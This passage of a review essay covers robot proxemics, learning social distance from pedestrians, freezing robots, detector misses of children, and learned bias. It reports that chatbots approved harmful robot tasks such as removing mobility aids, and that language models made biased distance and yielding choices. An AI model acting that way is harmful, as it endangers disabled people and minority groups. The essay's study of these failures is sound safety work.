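There is only weak evidence that a manufacturer could use personal characteristics to predict these differences and set the distance in advance. *Assessing pedestrian responses to autonomous and personal mobility robots* (Wojcikiewicz, Billard and Paez-Granados, 2026) reports that Leichtmann and Nitsch's meta-analysis of 27 studies found small or inconsistent effects of gender, the robot's general type of appearance, and whether the person or the robot approaches.

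Findings on the direction of approach conflict. In *Investigating the Proxemics Shape in Social Navigation*, people wanted more distance when a robot came from the front than from behind, and it made no difference whether they were sitting or standing. *Advancing a taxonomy of proxemics for socially aware robot navigation* (Nahum, Edan and Oron-Gilad, 2026) cites another study in which people wanted more distance when the robot came from behind. Eye contact may explain the first result, and being unable to see the robot may explain the second. *Preferred Distance in Human–Drone Interaction* reports that people prefer about 1 metre between themselves and human strangers in every direction.

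Experience seems to have a more consistent effect. *A proxemics game between festival visitors and an industrial robot* (2021) describes earlier research in which people let a robot come closer after one or two sessions, and their preferences then stayed about the same. A distance that suits a household on the first day may therefore be unnecessarily large a week later. As for age, Wojcikiewicz and colleagues mention a study in which many adults stopped within the personal zone on first meeting a robot, while children stayed in the social zone. Nahum and colleagues reviewed 39 experiments from 2020 to 2025. Only one examined age, none examined culture, and 30 took place in laboratories.

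A later study shows why guessing at cultural differences would be risky. Iandolo, López de la Nieta and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural and relational factors in interpersonal distance regulation*, showed 305 students in Spain, Italy and Japan figures that walked towards them on a laptop screen. The students pressed a key when a figure seemed too close. On a path of 10.36 units, Spanish students stopped the figures 8.42 units away on average, Italians 7.72 and Japanese 7.34. Earlier in-person research had generally found the reverse, with people in Mediterranean countries more tolerant of closeness than people in Asia. Only one of the six figures was a robot, the averages combine all six, and the national groups differed in gender balance and field of study. So the study is evidence that the setting can change a cultural pattern, but a manufacturer couldn't use it to choose a distance for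 each country.

### Learning distances from pedestrians

Robots can also learn how much room to leave by observing people. Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues used two sets of recordings for this in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In one, four people walked between numbered positions in a room for an hour, reading newspaper articles at each stop so that they wouldn't think about how they walked. The other covers 12 minutes of pedestrians at a hotel entrance.

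The method treats an encounter as one joint choice of paths by everyone involved, because each person's path depends on where the others go. The probability of a set of paths x is

P(x) ∝ exp(−θ · f(x))

This is the noisily rational model again, with costs in place of rewards. The features f are travel time, acceleration, speed, closeness to walls and closeness to other people. Closeness accumulates at a rate of 1/d² per second, where d is the distance in metres. A second spent 2 metres from somebody adds 0.25, while a second at 1 metre adds 1 and at half a metre adds 4.

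As in the IRL methods above, training compares the recordings with the behaviour predicted by the current weights θ. If the predicted paths contain more of a feature, such as closeness, than the recorded ones, its weight rises, and if they contain less, it falls.

Small changes to the weights can't explain why people pass on the left or the right, so a second part of the model learns the probability of each combination of sides. Its features include which side people pass on and whether somebody walks through the middle of a group. The researchers point out that this part can learn local customs about which side to pass on.

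On a robot, the same model predicts the most likely paths for the robot and everyone nearby, and the robot follows the path predicted for it. The robot replans five times a second. In one test on a robotic wheelchair, the model predicted that a pedestrian would pass an obstacle on one side, but the pedestrian kept heading for the other, so the wheelchair replanned and gave way.

Kretzschmar and colleagues showed ten people 40 animated paths each and asked whether a person or a program had produced them. The participants judged 79% of the real human paths to be human, compared with 68% of the learned model's paths and 35% of those from an older model based on hand-written forces. Because they only watched animations, the result doesn't show how comfortable they would have been walking beside the robot.

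Other researchers have asked more directly about comfort or safety. In *Socially Compliant Navigation Dataset (SCAND)* (2022), 14 people compared a standard planner with a robot trained to copy human-driven demonstrations. On average, they rated the trained robot 4.71 for safety and 4.39 for social compliance, and the planner 2.89 and 2.86. *RLSLM* (2025) combines reinforcement learning with a hand-written model of social distance. In virtual reality, people rated its paths as more comfortable than those of two other methods, and it avoided needlessly wide detours. Both demonstrations and written rules can therefore produce movement that people like, at least in short tests of walking past.

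A robot that learns only from pedestrians learns how much room people leave for each other, which may be less than they want from a robot. Wojcikiewicz and colleagues studied recordings of real crowds from Switzerland, the United States and South Korea. Pedestrians left up to 0.23 metres more room around the fastest robots, which usually moved at about 1.5 m/s, than around other people. The difference shrank to 0.05 metres in the densest crowds and was small and inconsistent around a mostly stationary robot. Pedestrians didn't turn or brake more sharply for robots, so they probably made small adjustments early. The robots also differed in appearance and location, so speed may not be the only cause. Still, an engineer who trains a fast robot on pedestrian data should probably make it leave some extra room.

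### When the robot has to come closer

A single distance for every task would have to be short enough for a handover, and so would be too short for passing somebody in a corridor. It might be even further below the distance people want from a robot that follows them. In *The Influence of Distance and Lateral Offset of Follow Me Robots*, people were more comfortable when the robot followed in Hall's social zone than in the closer personal zone.

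A corridor can be too narrow for a robot to pass a person at a fixed minimum distance. Nahum and colleagues put the average width of an indoor corridor at 0.9 to 1.2 metres. Based on measurements from the corridor experiment, a person and a robot like Pepper together take up about 88 cm. Even with both pressed against the walls, that leaves at most 32 cm between them in a 1.2-metre corridor and 2 cm in a 0.9-metre one. A robot with a fixed minimum distance of 36 cm could not pass in either. It could wait at a doorway, or stop against the wall and let the person decide whether to squeeze by. The cost function of Kretzschmar and colleagues allows closer passes when a detour would take too long. That exception is reasonable for a comfort preference but not for a rule against collisions.

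A robot has to touch a patient to lift them, so no minimum distance can apply between the patient and the robot's arms. Most proxemics studies measure how a robot passes somebody or stops in front of them, so they give little guidance on lifting. *A proxemics game between festival visitors and an industrial robot* mentions earlier evidence that people let robots come closer for physical interaction. *SRL Proxemics* (2026), which concerns robotic limbs that people wear, argues that distance from the body is an inadequate measure when the robot is always in contact with it. For lifting, the relevant measures are probably how hard the robot presses, where it holds the patient and whether it can support their weight. A minimum distance should still apply to the nurse standing beside the bed.

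Someone who has fallen may also need the robot to come close but be unable to ask for help. If the robot keeps its usual distance, it might not hear a quiet answer or be able to bring a phone within reach. Trying to lift the person at once could make an injury worse. A sensible rule would let the robot approach slowly, speak and call for help, but not lift anyone unless it was designed to do so and somebody competent had approved it. The robot would also have to distinguish a fall from someone stretching on the floor.

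### Making the rule depend on speed, task or consent

The simplest condition is speed. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) uses a reward term that penalises fast movement near people more than slow movement:

r = −α (1 + v / v_max) × Σ max(0, 1 − dᵢ / d_comfort)

Here v is the robot's speed, dᵢ is its distance from person i, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If d_comfort is 1 metre and one person is half a metre away, the penalty is 0.5α when the robot is barely moving and α at full speed. Computing the term requires only the robot's speed and people's positions, so the robot can apply it without information about the task.

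Crowd recordings suggest that people give faster robots more room. In one dataset, pedestrians left about 0.4 metres more for each additional metre per second of robot speed, or 0.2 metres in dense crowds. But people aren't always more comfortable with slower robots. Oechsner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people preferred a robot to pass at 80 cm/s unless it came as close as 60 cm. At larger distances, they disliked the slowest speed because they had to wait.

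A rule that depends on the task requires the robot to know more. Rahmah, Setyawan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human–Robot Proxemics Based on Human Communication Theory*, combine a person's activity, whether a handover is taking place, how risky the object is and how anxious the person is about robots into an index H. The robot's stopping distance is then

D = D_min + (D_max − D_min) × H

and its speed is v_max × (1 − H). With their limits of 15 and 120 cm, an index of 0.2 gives a distance of 36 cm and an index of 0.8 gives 99 cm. The robot has to recognise the activity and the object, and each person has to fill in a questionnaire. The researchers worked with only nine participants and checked the formula partly on made-up data, so the particular weights mean little.

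Mistakes about the task can also be dangerous. If the robot misclassifies someone reaching for the salt as waiting for a knife, a handover rule will bring the knife towards their hand. The exception to the ordinary protection should therefore apply only to the person receiving the object, and only while they appear ready to take it.

Rules about contact should also depend on consent. Someone who holds out a hand for a cup has probably agreed to a handover, but not to being lifted. The robot has to know who agreed, what they agreed to and whether they still agree, and it should back away when they pull back or say stop. A carer may have to decide for a patient who can't answer, so the robot also needs to know who has that authority. Excessive force can harm people even if they consented, so a limit on force should apply whatever anyone has agreed to.

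### What every task can share

A rule against harmful contact is the part of "keep a safe distance" that can apply in every task. The robot must be able to stop before reaching a person who isn't expecting contact, and it must limit its speed and force when contact is part of the job. The distance and force limits will differ between robots and tasks, but the rule itself doesn't depend on personal preference, so engineers can reasonably make it a hard constraint.

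People also generally seem to want more room from a faster robot, and a slower, more distant approach from one carrying a dangerous object. The exact distances vary with the person, the task, the setting and how long the person has known the robot. It therefore makes sense to represent comfort as a penalty that each household can adjust. Methods such as MOCI, which separates shared constraints from personal preferences, might help robots learn this penalty. Which side to pass on depends on local custom, but there is too little evidence to say how much else varies by culture.

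Differences between tasks matter for methods such as multi-task ICL, which learn one constraint from many tasks and treat an expert's behaviour in one task as evidence for all of them. If the recordings include handovers, the robot may learn that a gripper 20 cm from somebody's chest is acceptable, and later carry a plate that close to a person who is looking the other way. To prevent this, the state has to include whether the person is waiting to receive something. If engineers leave handovers out of the recordings instead, the robot may learn a constraint that forbids it to hand anyone a cup.

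## How wrong or harmful constraints get in and what they do

Including recordings of handovers can make the robot lose a constraint it needs elsewhere, while leaving them out can make it learn a spurious one. The robot can also have the right constraint but misperceive the scene. Other constraints accurately reflect what people do but shouldn't, such as keeping further away from guests of a particular race.

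| Error | How it could get into the kitchen robot | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| A needed constraint is missing | The engineer never thought about walking frames | Tidies a guest's walking frame into a corner |
| A harmless act is forbidden | Nobody demonstrated passing between two people | Waits indefinitely while two guests chat in front of the table |
| The rule is right but the robot misperceives the scene | The person detector misses small people | Passes a toddler as closely as it would pass a chair |
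| The rule copies an unjust norm | Demonstrators leave more room around guests of one race | Does the same in every job |

Sharing a constraint across jobs doesn't necessarily make errors more common, but it makes them occur together. Suppose an engineer writes a separate rule for each of ten jobs, with an independent 5% chance of forgetting walking frames in each rule. The expected number of faulty jobs is 0.5, and the chance that all ten are faulty is about one in ten trillion. With one shared rule, the expected number is still 0.5, but the chance that all ten are faulty is 5%. If that happens, the household has no correct job to compare the others with, although a single repair fixes them all.

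The robot can also make the error and still complete its task, as the benchmarks that counted violations in successful attempts showed. For example, it can tidy a kitchen but leave a guest's walking frame where the guest can no longer reach it.

### When a needed constraint is missing

A constraint can be missing because the engineer forgot it, the situation never came up in the recordings, or a language model treated the relevant feature as unimportant. In each case, the reward does not distinguish the walking frame from other clutter.

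Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested whether language models would supply such constraints. They gave four chatbots from December 2023 a list of tasks for a robot with arms, some ordinary, such as making coffee, and 31 harmful. The chatbots rated how feasible each task was and, in one version of the test, whether it was acceptable. HuggingChat, running Llama 2, rated ten of the harmful tasks acceptable, ChatGPT eight, Gemini three and Copilot one. The only harmful task that all four approved was taking away people's mobility aids and putting them in a corner.

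The chatbots' answers depended heavily on how the task was worded. All four rejected sexual predation when the task named it, but ChatGPT and HuggingChat approved taking pictures of the shower room every 15 minutes. A filter for dangerous words would miss an instruction like that. Asking whether each task was acceptable, as well as feasible, reduced the share of wrong answers from about a fifth to about an eighth.

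The researchers ran each prompt only once per version, and no robot carried out the tasks. They counted a system as unsafe if it approved even one harmful task, so the test is better for finding gaps than for estimating how often a robot would act on them. Whether a task is harmful can also depend on the setting. One task was to take someone a photo and tell them that everything will be safe if they hand over $200, which is blackmail in an office but could be an ordinary sale in an art gallery. The chatbots are three years old and newer models may well do better, but the mobility aid example is still a useful warning because moving the aid looks so much like tidying.

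### When the robot forbids something harmless

In the ant's maze discussed earlier, a method that learned from a single task inferred spurious constraints, marking open floor as wall. A robot can also falsely treat open space as blocked while it is moving, if its predictions of where people will go are too pessimistic. Trautman and Krause (2010) call this the "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours even though a usable path exists.

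Suppose two guests stand 2 metres apart, and the robot assumes each could move up to half a metre per second in any direction. After two seconds, each guest could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 1 metre. The two circles touch, so the gap between the guests closes in the robot's plan, even though neither guest has moved.

Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that even perfect predictions of people's movements would not solve this problem. If several people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, an accurate forecast of each person's path leaves no gap. But people normally make room for someone coming the other way, so their paths depend on what the robot does. A planner that predicts people's paths first and then plans the robot's path around them leaves out this cooperation. Trautman's method predicts everyone's path jointly, including the robot's,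 as Kretzschmar and colleagues also did. An extended version allows each person several possible destinations.

Trautman tested the idea in 488 runs in a university cafeteria at its busiest times. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015), the journal version, reports that the extended method did about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control, in crowds of up to nearly 0.8 people per square metre. A planner with no model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Trautman notes that very evasive paths can themselves be dangerous, and in one run the robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people.

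Later systems deal with freezing in different ways:

- *Frozone* (2020) doesn't count on cooperation. It predicts where pedestrians are likely to box the robot in and steers around that zone, in crowds of up to about one person per square metre.
- *L2B* (2020) lets the robot address people to clear a path. This could be unfair to somebody who can't easily move aside.
- *Look Further* (2026) has the robot start adjusting its path from 8 metres away, before anyone has to give way.

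According to *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026), many demonstrations in dense crowds do not report tests at densities higher than those used in development, so it is hard to tell how well these solutions work in denser crowds.

The way researchers score robots can encourage too much caution. In the experiments in *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (2026), some navigation methods intruded less on people's space but failed to reach the goal within the 90-second limit. A score based only on intrusions would rank those methods highly, and a robot that never moved would get a perfect score. People's ratings can have the same effect. *Look Further* describes a study of a delivery robot in a hotel corridor, in which people rated stopping as the most polite and most trusted behaviour. A robot that learned from those ratings alone would probably stop too often, because the person waiting for the delivery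 gives no rating.

Stopping is safe only if the robot stops somewhere safe. A robot that freezes in a kitchen doorway could block an escape route, and an arm that freezes while holding a tea towel above a lit burner could start a fire. So engineers need to specify what the robot should do when every path looks forbidden. For the arm, that might mean moving slowly away from the burner, with a strict limit on force, before stopping.

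### When the rule is right but the robot misperceives the scene

A rule such as "stay 0.91 metres from people" protects only the people the robot detects. If the detector misses a child, the robot may calculate the distance to the nearest person as 3 metres when it is really half a metre. The controller then meets its limit according to the calculated distance, and its records show nothing wrong.

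In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured how often detectors miss pedestrians from different groups. They labelled pedestrians by apparent age and gender in 8,311 images, used existing labels for skin tone, and ran eight detectors on the images. The table shows the percentage of people missed in each group, averaged over the detectors.

| Comparison | Missed in one group | Missed in the other |
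|---|---|---|
| Children and adults | 43.9% | 23.8% |
| Women and men, all images | 21.5% | 20.3% |
| Women and men, at night | 36.6% | 33.2% |
| Darker and lighter skin | 29.7% | 30.2% |

All eight detectors missed children more often than adults, and this age gap was by far the largest. Even Faster R-CNN, one of the two best detectors, missed 26% of children but only 5% of adults. Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they take up less of the image. The gap between women and men was significant only at night.

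The average difference by skin tone was not significant, and three of the detectors missed people with lighter skin significantly more often. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) also reports a detector that did better on people with darker skin by every measure except its confidence in correct detections. These results conflict with an earlier audit, cited by Azeem and colleagues, in which detectors missed darker-skinned people more often. Li and colleagues point out that this audit used one dataset and two general-purpose detectors. The direction of the gap therefore seems to depend on the detector and the images, so an engineer can't assume that a new detector has the same gap as an old one, or that it has no gap.

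A robot that checks for people many times a second has more than one chance to detect a child, but if the detector misses a child because they are small or partly behind a chair, it will probably miss them in the next image too. The chance of ten misses in a row is therefore probably higher than the roughly 0.03% it would be if each check missed 44% of children independently. Li and colleagues also left out heavily hidden pedestrians, though heavily hidden people would be common in a kitchen.

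Engineers can avoid some of these errors by not classifying objects. A factory scanner that can't tell workers from carts would protect a child as much as an adult. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose a shorter safety distance for carts, which would give less protection to a person the system mistook for a cart.

### When the robot learns an unjust rule correctly

If the people in the recordings treat some groups differently, a robot that copies them faithfully will do so too. More accurate learning makes this error worse, although it reduces the others. Hurtado, Londoño and Valada (2021) warn in *From Learning to Relearning* that navigation learned from people can reproduce their discrimination.

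People sometimes leave different amounts of room for different groups. Dietrich and Sands (2023), in *Seeing racial avoidance on New York City streets*, used traffic cameras to observe 3,552 pedestrians, 93% of whom did not appear to be Black. According to The Journalist's Resource's *Research*, two young men stood talking near the middle of the pavement. Sometimes both were Black and sometimes both were white, and the pairs were similar in clothing, height, weight and age. On average, pedestrians passed about 4 inches (10 cm) further from the Black men than from the white men. Frese (2025), in *Report for the Nature Human Behaviour Mass Reproduction Initiative*, reproduced the result from the original data and found that it held up in many alternative analyses, but not all.

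The evidence from Berlin is less clear. In Legewie, Shiffer-Sebba and colleagues' *A comment on "Seeing racial avoidance on New York City streets"* (2025), pedestrians passed about 15 cm further from men of Middle Eastern descent in religious Muslim clothing than from white men in jeans. Some streets showed the opposite pattern, and the overall difference was statistically significant under some methods of analysis but not others. Since the men's clothing and ethnicity changed together, the study can't separate their effects.

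A robot could learn such a difference without anybody labelling race. Suppose passing someone at distance d costs w/d² for closeness and kd for the longer detour. The total is lowest when

d³ = 2w / k

so the closeness weight w has to grow with the cube of the distance. If demonstrators pass most guests at 1 metre but Black guests at 1.1 metres, a single weight cannot explain both distances. A reward network that reads camera images can fit the recordings better by raising the weight for people with darker skin by 33%, since 1.1³ is 1.33. More recordings from the same people would make the robot more certain of that difference. If the reward depends only on the distance to the nearest person, as in many hand-picked feature lists, the method has to settle on one weight for everybody.

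With a hard limit, the same 10 cm difference could make the robot refuse to serve someone. Suppose it learns from the closest passes in the recordings to stay at least 1 metre from one guest and 1.1 metres from another, and the only free place to put a cup is 1.05 metres from the guest it is serving. It would serve the first guest but not the second, however large the reward for finishing the job. None of the street studies trained a robot, and people may behave differently when they guide a robot arm than when they walk. The example shows how a robot could learn the difference but doesn't prove that any robot has.

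Language models can bring in similar rules from their training text. Azeem and colleagues asked two older models, a version of GPT-3.5 and the small open model Mistral 7B, to complete sentences about how a robot should treat different people. In one task, the models predicted whether a person would prefer the robot to stand close, at a moderate distance or far away. GPT-3.5 gave "far" the highest probability only for an autistic person, and Mistral did so for atheist and Jewish people. GPT-3.5 was also much more likely to choose a nondisabled person to cook dinner, even when the other person's disability would not affect their cooking.

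Some of the bias was against advantaged groups. In a rescue task, both models tended to give low priority to groups such as white and able-bodied people. Small changes in wording also changed the results. GPT-3.5 rated "Gypsy" people as untrustworthy but not "Romani" people, although both words refer to the same group.

In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,157 descriptions of real street scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross. They asked language models whether the car should stop, adding only a detail about the pedestrian, such as gender or disability. Qwen-3 chose to stop 92% of the time when the description gave no gender, 61% when the pedestrian was female and 10% when the pedestrian was paralysed. Other models nearly always chose to stop, but Llama 3.1's rate fell to 95% for paralysed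 pedestrians, and GPT-4o's rate showed some differences of about half a percentage point.

The researchers also tested models on photographs. They couldn't find pictures that differed only in the pedestrian, so they compared each model's decisions with its own classifications of the pedestrians. Qwen-2.5-VL chose to stop for 7% of people it classified as having fair skin and for none it classified as having very dark skin. SPHINX showed the opposite pattern, choosing to stop for 20% of people it classified as Black and 10% of those it classified as white. These comparisons are weaker evidence because the pictures also differed in other ways. Most of the models were small, partly because a car would have to run them on board, and none controlled a vehicle.

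### When the robot misunderstands the demonstrator

Robots infer rewards by assuming something about how people choose. If the assumption is wrong, even careful demonstrations can still produce any of these errors. Suppose an open cupboard door blocks the wide route past a seated person, so a demonstrator can pass only at 10, 15 or 20 cm and chooses 20. If the robot doesn't register the door, it assumes they could have passed at any distance up to a metre and preferred 20 cm. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) analyses such mistakes. In the extreme case, the robot takes the person's best available choice for the worst one and infers nearly the opposite of what they want.

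People may also plan less far ahead than the robot assumes. *Human irrationality* (2021) considers a person who looks only a few steps ahead and heads for a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a larger one further away. A robot that assumes the person is noisily rational infers that the two rewards are about equal. In simulations, this wrong assumption did much more damage than short-sightedness and other irrational habits that the robot knew about.

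A robot can't learn from behaviour alone how a person makes choices. Someone who always picks the best path under one reward acts exactly like someone who always picks the worst path under the opposite reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier proofs that inferring both a person's reward and their way of choosing is generally impossible, and that a wrong model of the person almost always leads to a wrong reward.

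How wrong the reward can be is the subject of Hong, Bhatia and Dragan's *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022). They prove that when actions are continuous, like the movements of an arm, there is no upper limit on the damage from a small modelling error other than the size of the space of rewards. For any set of recordings and any model of the person, however small the permitted error in the model, there is a possible demonstrator for whom

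‖θ̂ − θ*‖² > ½ × (the largest squared distance between any two rewards)

Here θ̂ is the inferred set of weights and θ* is the true one. Suppose the only weight is on closeness to people and it lies between −4 and 4. The largest squared distance between two possible weights is 64, so the squared error can be more than 32 and the weight can be off by more than 5.6. Weights that far apart in this range must have opposite signs, so the robot would mistake a dislike of closeness for a liking, or the reverse.

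The proof constructs a demonstrator who matches the robot's model except on the exact movements in the recordings, where the probabilities are very different. Those movements are such a tiny part of everything the arm could do that the overall difference stays small, but they are all the data the robot has. Hong and colleagues consider such a demonstrator unlikely in practice.

They also prove a more reassuring result. It requires that the log-probability of each action be strongly concave in the weights, meaning that its graph curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Roughly, if a stronger dislike of closeness makes someone less likely to pass close by, an even stronger dislike must not make them more likely to do it again. Then

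average of ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2 / c) × D

where D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's action probabilities and the model's, over the states the person visits. If c is 0.5 and D is 0.02, the average squared error is at most 0.08, so a typical weight error is below about 0.3. Halving the modelling error halves the bound. In tests on grids and a simulated moon-landing game, including one with a bias estimated from real players, small modelling errors did not cause large reward errors.

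The condition can fail even in simple navigation problems. It also fails if nobody enters the kitchen during the recordings, because the demonstrator then behaves the same way whatever the weight on closeness to people, and c is zero. The theorem also assumes that the data identify a single reward, and it limits the error in the weights, not in the robot's behaviour. Hong and colleagues note that a new environment can magnify a small disagreement between two rewards, which is a particular concern for a constraint meant to work everywhere.

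Schwarzer and colleagues collect examples of behaviour for which the true reward is known and train a network to predict the reward directly, so they don't have to choose a model of the demonstrator. With enough suitable data, the network approaches the best prediction anyone could make from the behaviour. In simulated arm tasks, it learned from badly flawed demonstrations, but the flaws were also simulated. For a household robot, people would have to supply the true rewards for the training examples, and if they shared an unjust habit, the network would learn it as part of the reward.

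### Which checks would catch which errors

Adding demonstrators doesn't correct a habit they all share, so varied demonstrators help most when their habits differ. In ordinary IRL, the robot learns something like an average, so if half the demonstrators leave an extra 10 cm around some guests, it leaves about 5 cm extra. Constraint methods such as Scobee and Sastry's must allow everything in the recordings, so one demonstrator who passes every guest at 1 metre can keep the robot from learning a larger minimum distance for some of them. A careless demonstrator can remove a needed limit in the same way.

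Tests across groups can find unequal detection, as Li and colleagues did with street images, but they need enough people in each group. That study had only 591 labelled children against 19,524 adults. Differences in passing distance also take many trials to detect. If the distance has a standard deviation of 30 cm, a test needs about 140 passes per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10 cm gap. The groups should include combinations of characteristics. When Azeem and colleagues asked Mistral whether an office would be dirty, the probability was about 0.2 for a white autistic man and 0.5 for a Black autistic man.

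Counterfactual tests need fewer trials because they change only who is in the scene. Yoldas and colleagues did this with text. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) does it with photographs, editing the face to change apparent race and gender while keeping the pose, clothes and background. An engineer could run similar edits through a learned reward and check whether the robot's best path changes. Someone must first decide which changes should matter, since a robot probably should leave more room for a toddler than for an adult.

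If a test finds a difference, engineers could remove descriptions of people's identity before the model makes its decision. Yoldas and colleagues suggest this because the models chose to stop more often, on average, when they had no such information. They did not test it as a remedy, and Mistral stopped less often when the description left out gender. A model can also add identity information without being asked for it. When asked only to describe the traffic, one model mentioned the pedestrian's gender in 258 of 3,346 scenes.

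An inspector could look for missing or unjust rules in readable constraints such as Cho and colleagues' logical formulas, although their test on a physical arm did not involve moving around people. Reading the rules would not reveal that a detector misses children, or that a language model interprets a neutral phrase such as "keep a suitable distance" differently for different guests.

Of the errors described here, excess caution has been tested most realistically, in Trautman's cafeteria. The studies of discrimination and unequal detection used sentences or images, and Azeem and colleagues argue that systems should pass such tests before being used on a robot. A physical version could follow the New York design, with people of similar build and clothing taking turns in the same kitchen chair while the robot repeats the same job.

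Some errors will appear only once robots are in people's homes. Azeem and colleagues point to aviation, where accident investigations led to better procedures, training and equipment. This approach suits errors that someone notices and reports, such as a missing walking frame or a robot stuck in a doorway. Nobody is likely to report an extra 10 cm, which someone would notice only by comparing many encounters. Hurtado and colleagues propose that robots monitor their own decisions for systematic bias and update their behaviour when they find it, but the researchers also point out that learned navigation has no standard measure of fairness. Comparing encounters would also require records of who was present, which many households might not want a robot to keep.
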